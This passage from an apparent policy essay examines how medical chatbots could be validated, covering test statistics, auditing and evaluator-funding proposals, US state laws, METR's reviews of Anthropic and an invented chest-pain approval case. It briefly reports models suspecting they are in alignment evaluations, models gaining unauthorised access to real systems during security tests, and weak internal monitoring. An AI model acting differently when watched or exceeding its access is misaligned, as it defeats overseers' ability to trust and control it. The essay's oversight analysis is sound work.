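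A code may also protect the profession at the public's expense. When the American Medical Association considered it unethical for doctors to work with chiropractors, a test based on its code would have failed a chatbot that helped a doctor refer a patient to one.

### New versions, rare failures and test awareness

Models change faster than researchers can publish. Tan and colleagues' study came out in March 2026, and the newest model in it dated from August 2025. Even the Mount Sinai team, which tested ChatGPT Health within days of its launch, needed another six weeks to publish. Epstein shows how quickly scores can change. The only OpenAI model in the test in July scored 77%, and by September GPT-6 Astra Pro had scored 93%. A new version is not always better, though. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max scored 65% in July, and its successor scored 57% in September. That drop could be chance, but it is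 a good reason to test each version instead of assuming it has improved.

Small tests also miss rare failures. If a chatbot fails with probability *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A chatbot with a perfect score in 300 trials could therefore have a failure rate of about 1%. If 100,000 people a year asked it about an emergency (an invented figure), 1,000 of them could get a dangerous answer. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

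The trials also have to be independent, and rewording one case 16 times does not produce 16 independent trials. ChatGPT Health's 128 correct responses on textbook emergencies would rule out a failure rate above about 2% if they were independent, but they covered only four conditions. A chatbot that always failed on half of all types of emergency would still have about a 6% chance (0.5⁴) of passing on four types chosen at random. If the psychiatric test's 415 emergency trials were independent, they would put the failure rate between about 4% and 8%. The researchers reported a wider range of 1.8% to 15.9%, presumably because many of the trials shared a case or a chatbot.

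Each new model version needs new trials, because a change that improves most answers can make others worse. A society that wanted 300 independent cases for each of 30 emergencies would need 9,000 cases per version. Its members could not grade that many by hand, so they would have to use an AI grader and check a sample of its grades. The society would also need to keep most of the cases secret, as Epstein did with 112 of the 142 questions, or developers could train their models on them.

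A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Those tests were not about medical advice, and a model that recognises a medical test won't necessarily give better answers. But a prompt with four lettered options looks like an exam question. A validator could make its test harder to spot by mixing in real patients' questions, with their permission and without their names.

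### Follow-up questions, tone and cases without a guideline

Most of these tests give the chatbot one message and score its first reply. Google's cases supply the patient's history, examination and test results, which a doctor would normally have to gather. A chatbot that never asks whether a patient is pregnant or takes other medicines could get full marks. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' retest, 37% of the ordinary replies to patient-style messages included a question for the patient, and 60% made the advice conditional on information the model did not have, such as a blood sugar reading, but the test ended before any patient could answer. The researchers propose writing the patient's answers in advance, so that every model can ask its questions and get the same information.

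Tone can determine whether correct advice helps a patient. One reply might open by telling the patient to go to the emergency department now, while another might begin with three paragraphs about how well the patient is coping and mention the emergency department only at the end. Both match the guideline and would get the same mark, but a frightened person who wants to stay at home could easily stop reading the second before reaching the advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite research in which people misapplied a chatbot's advice even when it was right. To find out whether a system's tone is safe, researchers would have to show its replies to ordinary people and record what they decide to do.

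Guidelines also tend to deal with one disease at a time, while many older patients have several. A drug that one guideline recommends for the heart may harm the kidneys that another is meant to protect, and a patient who followed all the advice could end up with more treatment than anyone would choose. Test writers can't look up the right answer for such a patient. A society's own doctors would have to judge the chatbot's replies and publish how often they disagreed with each other.

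## How would a trustworthy arrangement be built, and how could it fail?

Auditors or licensed evaluators could also validate AI, as two proposals from 2026 suggest. Neither proposal deals mainly with medicine, but both have rules on money and access that most specialty societies lack. A good arrangement would probably combine those rules with the societies' medical knowledge.

### Auditing the developers

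*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors check the most capable ("frontier") AI systems and the companies that build them, much as accountants check a company's finances. An auditor would examine private material, test the company's claims about safety and publish a conclusion. The proposal covers misuse and theft, as well as failures such as a system giving false medical information.

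Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels by how much the auditor must take on trust. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company, but nobody can do this yet.

The lead auditor could not own shares in the company, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. Anyone moving between the audit firm and the company would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Public registers would list auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. An audit firm should also avoid depending on one client for much of its income. In other fields the usual limit is 10% or 15% of annual fees. A firm would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each below 15%, and Brundage and colleagues do not set a limit for AI because there are so few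 frontier developers.

A large medical society could easily meet such a limit because it also earns money from membership fees and conferences. But if one developer paid for the society's whole AI department, everyone in that department would depend on that developer's fees, even though they might be only 2% of the society's income. The limit should therefore apply to the department that does the validation.

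Some of these rules already appear in AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. It bars payment that depends on results. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a client, and lets them choose their methods. Evaluators should also report who they are, what they examined, what access they lacked and what they could not publish. A society could adopt AEF-1 alongside its guideline rules.

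Several of the proposal's 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they would benefit professionally from more auditing. They do acknowledge the current system's main weakness, that an auditor may go easy on a company to win its next contract. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors.

### Paying without choosing

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose and pay independent verification organisations, which are licensed groups of experts that check whether AI systems meet set requirements. AI companies would pay compulsory fees into a pool, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluator. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it could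 not pick a replacement. Evaluators would earn the same for a pass as for a fail, and nothing extra for finding more faults.

Kalkar and colleagues draw a lesson from credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Securities built on risky mortgages received top ratings. An AI developer could shop around among medical societies in the same way. Cardiologists, emergency doctors and family doctors could reasonably claim to judge advice on chest pain, and the developer would need approval from only one of them.

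A pool would stop companies from choosing a lenient evaluator, but evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole. If AI companies persuaded legislators to cut the fee, every evaluator would have less money. A voluntary pool would be weaker still. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, but the Board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

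All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they too may gain if evaluation becomes compulsory. But they openly acknowledge that most of the bodies in their plan, including the administrator, do not exist yet.

### What the law requires

Kalkar and colleagues list five American state laws on the subject, all from 2026. Only the one in Illinois makes evaluation compulsory.

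| Law | Enacted | What it does | Is evaluation compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 797 | April | Commissions a study of whether verification organisations would be useful | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | May | Sets up a pilot with up to five approved organisations | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | July | Requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | Yes, for catastrophic risks |
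| California SB 813 | September | Lets a state agency designate verification organisations | No |
| California AB 1405 | September | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 | No |

Ohio has a bill for voluntary licences, and under two federal proposals, licensed organisations would assess frontier developers twice a year. Both proposals focus on catastrophic risks, as does a draft bill that Anthropic has offered to Congress. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic's draft would have the government act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model. A chatbot that told people with heart attacks to stay at home could kill far more than 50 people, one at a time, without meeting that test.

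No law in the table requires anyone to validate a medical chatbot. A professional society that wanted to validate one would therefore need developers to volunteer, or customers such as hospitals and insurers to refuse to buy unvalidated products.

### What METR learned from private documents

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, has seen more of a developer's private material than most outsiders. Its reviews of Anthropic show how much such access can change a judgement.

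In its August 2026 *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in its own models as "low", up from "very low" according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment means roughly that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the internal version of the report. They thought the rating was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public report might have agreed with the rating but trusted the safeguards too much.

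The two versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic said the work was not yet going twice as fast. In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public statement was accurate but hid how close the company thought it was to twofold. A medical developer could similarly announce that its chatbot missed "fewer than 1%" of emergencies when its best estimate was 0.97%.

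Collecting records for an outsider can also uncover mistakes. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while assembling material for METR, staff came across a set of transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. In a separate exercise, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

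An evaluator with access may still be unable to publish what it finds. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and list what was missing, but readers still have to trust its conclusions. A medical validator should insist on publishing more, because publishing how many people a chatbot wrongly told to stay at home would tell other developers very little about how to build one.

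Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, although it removed nothing, and it has since given up that power. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for Internet UA, quotes the new terms, which let Anthropic redact only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, and let METR say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. A professional society should get written terms at least this good before it starts work.

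*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, apart from free use of the models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is nevertheless too close to the company. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, it works in a building that some of those employees also use, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. METR disclosed the first two points itself, and it does criticise Anthropic. In May, it found that part of an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). But the objection about access is serious. Rules on payment don't answer it, and only a contract or law that guarantees access would.

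Kalkar and colleagues cite concerns that AI evaluators and developers move in the same circles and think alike about risk. Doctors are less exposed to this problem, since most cardiologists, for example, have never met anyone who works at an AI company.

### A combined design

A specialty society would write the standard, because its members know which mistakes injure people. The standard would describe what the system should do in one particular use and which errors matter most. The society would also set the pass mark before anyone tested the system. Patients would sit on the panel that writes the standard, to say how much each risk and benefit matters to them. A methodologist without conflicts would chair it, as in the better guideline panels. A society that licenses its content to the developer or to a competitor would not take part.

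A separate technical body would turn the standard into test cases and run them. It would know how to keep cases secret and how to tell whether a model had recognised a test. Separating this work from setting the standard limits either body's ability to do favours, because the society cannot choose easy cases and the technical body cannot lower the pass mark. The pool's administrator would draw doctors at random from the profession to check a sample of the grades.

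The technical body would need the exact version on sale, the instructions the developer gives the product, users' complaints, and the results of internal tests, including the bad ones. If the developer refused to provide these, the technical body would report that it had too little evidence, and the society would not approve the product. Kalkar and colleagues recommend treating "too little evidence" as a valid finding, because otherwise a company could do better by hiding a fault than by admitting it.

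The pool would pay both the society and the technical body at rates fixed in advance. The society would then gain nothing directly by approving a product and could refuse one without losing a customer.

After seeing the results, the panel would vote on whether they met the standard. It would publish the count, each member's interests and any dissenters' reasons. A hospital might reasonably treat a vote of 7 to 5 differently from a unanimous one. Researchers could check whether members with ties to AI companies voted differently, as they have done for the FDA's committees. Some members might be less candid if their names were attached to their votes, so the panel could publish dissenting opinions anonymously.

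Kalkar and colleagues think an evaluator should provide evidence that regulators, courts and buyers can use in their own decisions, but should not approve AI systems itself. This limit makes sense for a technical body, which has no mandate to decide how many missed heart attacks are acceptable. But a small hospital may have nobody who can interpret a technical report, and a professional society can help by saying whether the results are good enough.

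Approval would cover one version of the model and one use. David Rhew, Microsoft's global chief medical officer, gave a practical reason for these limits when he said at an event on AI and values that models validated in one setting do not reliably work in another without adjustment (Healthcare Innovation, *Why Value Alignment Is Becoming Healthcare AI's Defining Issue*).

Approval would also expire on a fixed date, or earlier if the developer changed the model or new research changed the standard. But leading AI companies release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, while METR's November assessment occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. A review that thorough would often be out of date before it was finished. Brundage and colleagues suggest basing the frequency of each check on how fast its subject changes. The society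 could reconsider its standard once a year, the technical body could rerun the tests on each new version, and software could watch for sudden changes in between.

### Showing whose values a model follows

Some medical questions have no answer that a medical society could fairly require. In 2026 a group writing in *NEJM AI* discussed the case of a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia, who was refusing nutritional supplements. Her doctors had to decide whether to feed her through a tube against her will. Of the clinicians who considered the case, 47% put her autonomy first and 53% put preventing harm first, so a test with one correct answer would fail about half of them. Fourteen language models also disagreed with each other.

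The group proposes a label called Values In the Model. Patients, clinicians, insurers and others would answer a large set of cases like this one, and a tester would compare the model's choices with each group's. The label might show that a model's choices usually match those of most insurers but rarely those of most patients. The developer would also have to disclose whether it had trained the model towards a particular aim, such as recommending more treatment.

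This would make it harder for a society to present its members' preferences as medical fact, and a hospital buying the AI would know whose priorities it followed. But the label would be valid only for the instructions used in the test, and the testers would need to replace any test cases that became public.

A label also can't replace a pass mark, because a model could match patients' values exactly and still get a drug dose wrong. A validator should therefore use pass marks for questions that evidence can settle and labels for questions that depend on what people want.

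### An invented case: advice on chest pain

The following case is invented, including all its figures.

A company sells a general-purpose chatbot and wants it approved for one use, advising adults at home how soon to get help for chest pain. The chatbot can tell them to call an ambulance, see a doctor the same day or book an ordinary appointment.

The company pays its fee into the pool. The administrator asks the national societies of cardiologists and emergency doctors to write the standard together. The societies choose a panel of 12, with four cardiologists, three emergency doctors, two family doctors, two people who have had heart attacks, and a methodologist as chair. One cardiologist turns out to have graded answers for the company the year before, so the administrator asks for a replacement.

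The panel requires the chatbot to call an ambulance in more than 99% of emergencies and in no more than 30% of harmless cases. Without the second limit, a chatbot could pass by calling an ambulance for everyone. The panel approves the 30% limit by 9 votes to 3. The three emergency doctors want 20% because their departments are already full, and the panel publishes their reasons.

The technical body writes 1,000 emergencies and 1,000 harmless cases. Each case comes with the patient's answers to likely questions, so the chatbot can ask for more information. The chatbot can miss at most four of the 1,000 emergencies if the test is to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%. A chatbot with a true miss rate of 1% would do that well only about 3% of the time.

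The chatbot misses three of the 1,000 emergencies and recommends an ambulance in 22% of the harmless cases. It passes on these figures, but the company's private complaint records include six people with diabetes whom the chatbot told to wait. Diabetes can dull the pain of a heart attack, and only 40 of the emergencies involved someone with diabetes. The technical body writes 300 more cases like these, and the chatbot misses 12 (4%). The panel votes 10 to 2 against approval.

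The company retrains the chatbot to ask about diabetes. This makes it a new version, so the technical body tests it again with fresh cases. The chatbot now misses two of 1,000 emergencies, and one of another 500 involving diabetes. Both results meet the limit with 95% confidence. False alarms have risen to 28%, which is still acceptable. For comparison, the technical body tests a nurse-staffed telephone advice line on 200 of the emergencies, and the nurses miss six. The panel approves the chatbot by 10 votes to 2.

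The panel also publishes a value label. In one case, a 70-year-old with mild pain and a low risk of a heart attack dreads another night in an emergency department. Of those surveyed, 60% of patients, 35% of doctors and 65% of insurers' staff would wait until morning. The chatbot recommends waiting in 10% of its answers, so a health system can see that the chatbot is more cautious than all three groups.

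The approval applies to a named version of the chatbot and covers English-language advice for adults at home about how soon to get help for chest pain. It lasts six months or until the company changes the model. The company may quote the whole statement in advertisements but may not put the societies' names on the chatbot itself. Four months later, the company releases a new model, and the approval lapses. An insurer that had built the approved version into its own app would have needed a separate approval, because the insurer's instructions to the chatbot might discourage expensive hospital visits.

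The approved chatbot could still do harm. If 50,000 people a year consulted it during a real emergency and its miss rate was just under 1%, nearly 500 of them would get dangerous advice. The panel would have to defend that number in public. Its best argument would be that the nurses missed more often, although their six misses in 200 give only a rough estimate. People in pain may also describe their symptoms less clearly than the written cases did, so the technical body would need to follow up some real users.

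### How the design could fail

| Failure | Warning sign | Remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture by funders | Almost every product passes, or one company supplies much of the validator's income | Pooled fees, a limit on income from each client, and a chair without conflicts | Some for the chair, from clinical guidelines. None for pooled fees in AI |
| Protection of members | The standard demands a doctor's supervision without evidence that it helps | Give the human service the same test, and put outsiders on the panel | Some for outsiders, from clinical guidelines. The shared test is untested as a safeguard |
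| Picking the friendliest body | A company approaches several societies and announces only the approval | Let the administrator choose, and publish every application, including withdrawn ones | Credit ratings show the danger. The remedy is untested in AI |
| Stale approval | The version on sale is not the one on the certificate | Automatic expiry, and new tests for each version | Good evidence that scores change between versions. Expiry itself is untested for chatbots |
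| A seal read too broadly | Advertisements show the society's name without the approved use | Require the full statement, and ban logos | Untested |
| Blame shifted from the company | The company cites the approval when a patient sues | State in the contract that the company remains responsible | Untested, and dependent on local law |

The best-supported remedy is to have a methodologist chair the panel, as the American chest physicians did for their blood clot guideline. Reasonable evidence also supports giving reviewers access to private material, but that evidence comes from a few reviews of one company, which had agreed to be reviewed.

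Drug regulation is the closest precedent for pooled fees. American drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, and they cannot take a rejected drug to a different regulator. A pool for AI would need the same monopoly to work equally well. If companies could leave the pool and hire their own evaluators, those with the weakest products would probably leave first.

Stating limits on a seal may be the least reliable remedy, since many people will notice the society's name and skip the statement of what the seal covers. A society could test this cheaply before approving anything, by showing the statement to a few hundred patients and asking what they thought it covered. If many believed the chatbot could also advise on their medicines, the society would need different wording or no public seal.

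The law could make it easier to shift the blame. In Connecticut, a company that passes verification can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. One of the federal proposals would protect evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. If both rules applied to medical chatbots, an injured patient could face a company that uses its certificate as a defence and an evaluator that can be sued only for wilful misconduct. A society's contract with the company can keep the company responsible as between the two of them, but only legislators can protect the patient's claim.

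Most of the untested remedies would be fairly easy to try. Kalkar and colleagues suggest adding simulated cases to evaluators' ordinary work without telling them, as some forensic laboratories do with their examiners. The administrator of a pool could send several evaluators a chatbot with a known fault, such as the one involving diabetes, and give more work to those that found it.
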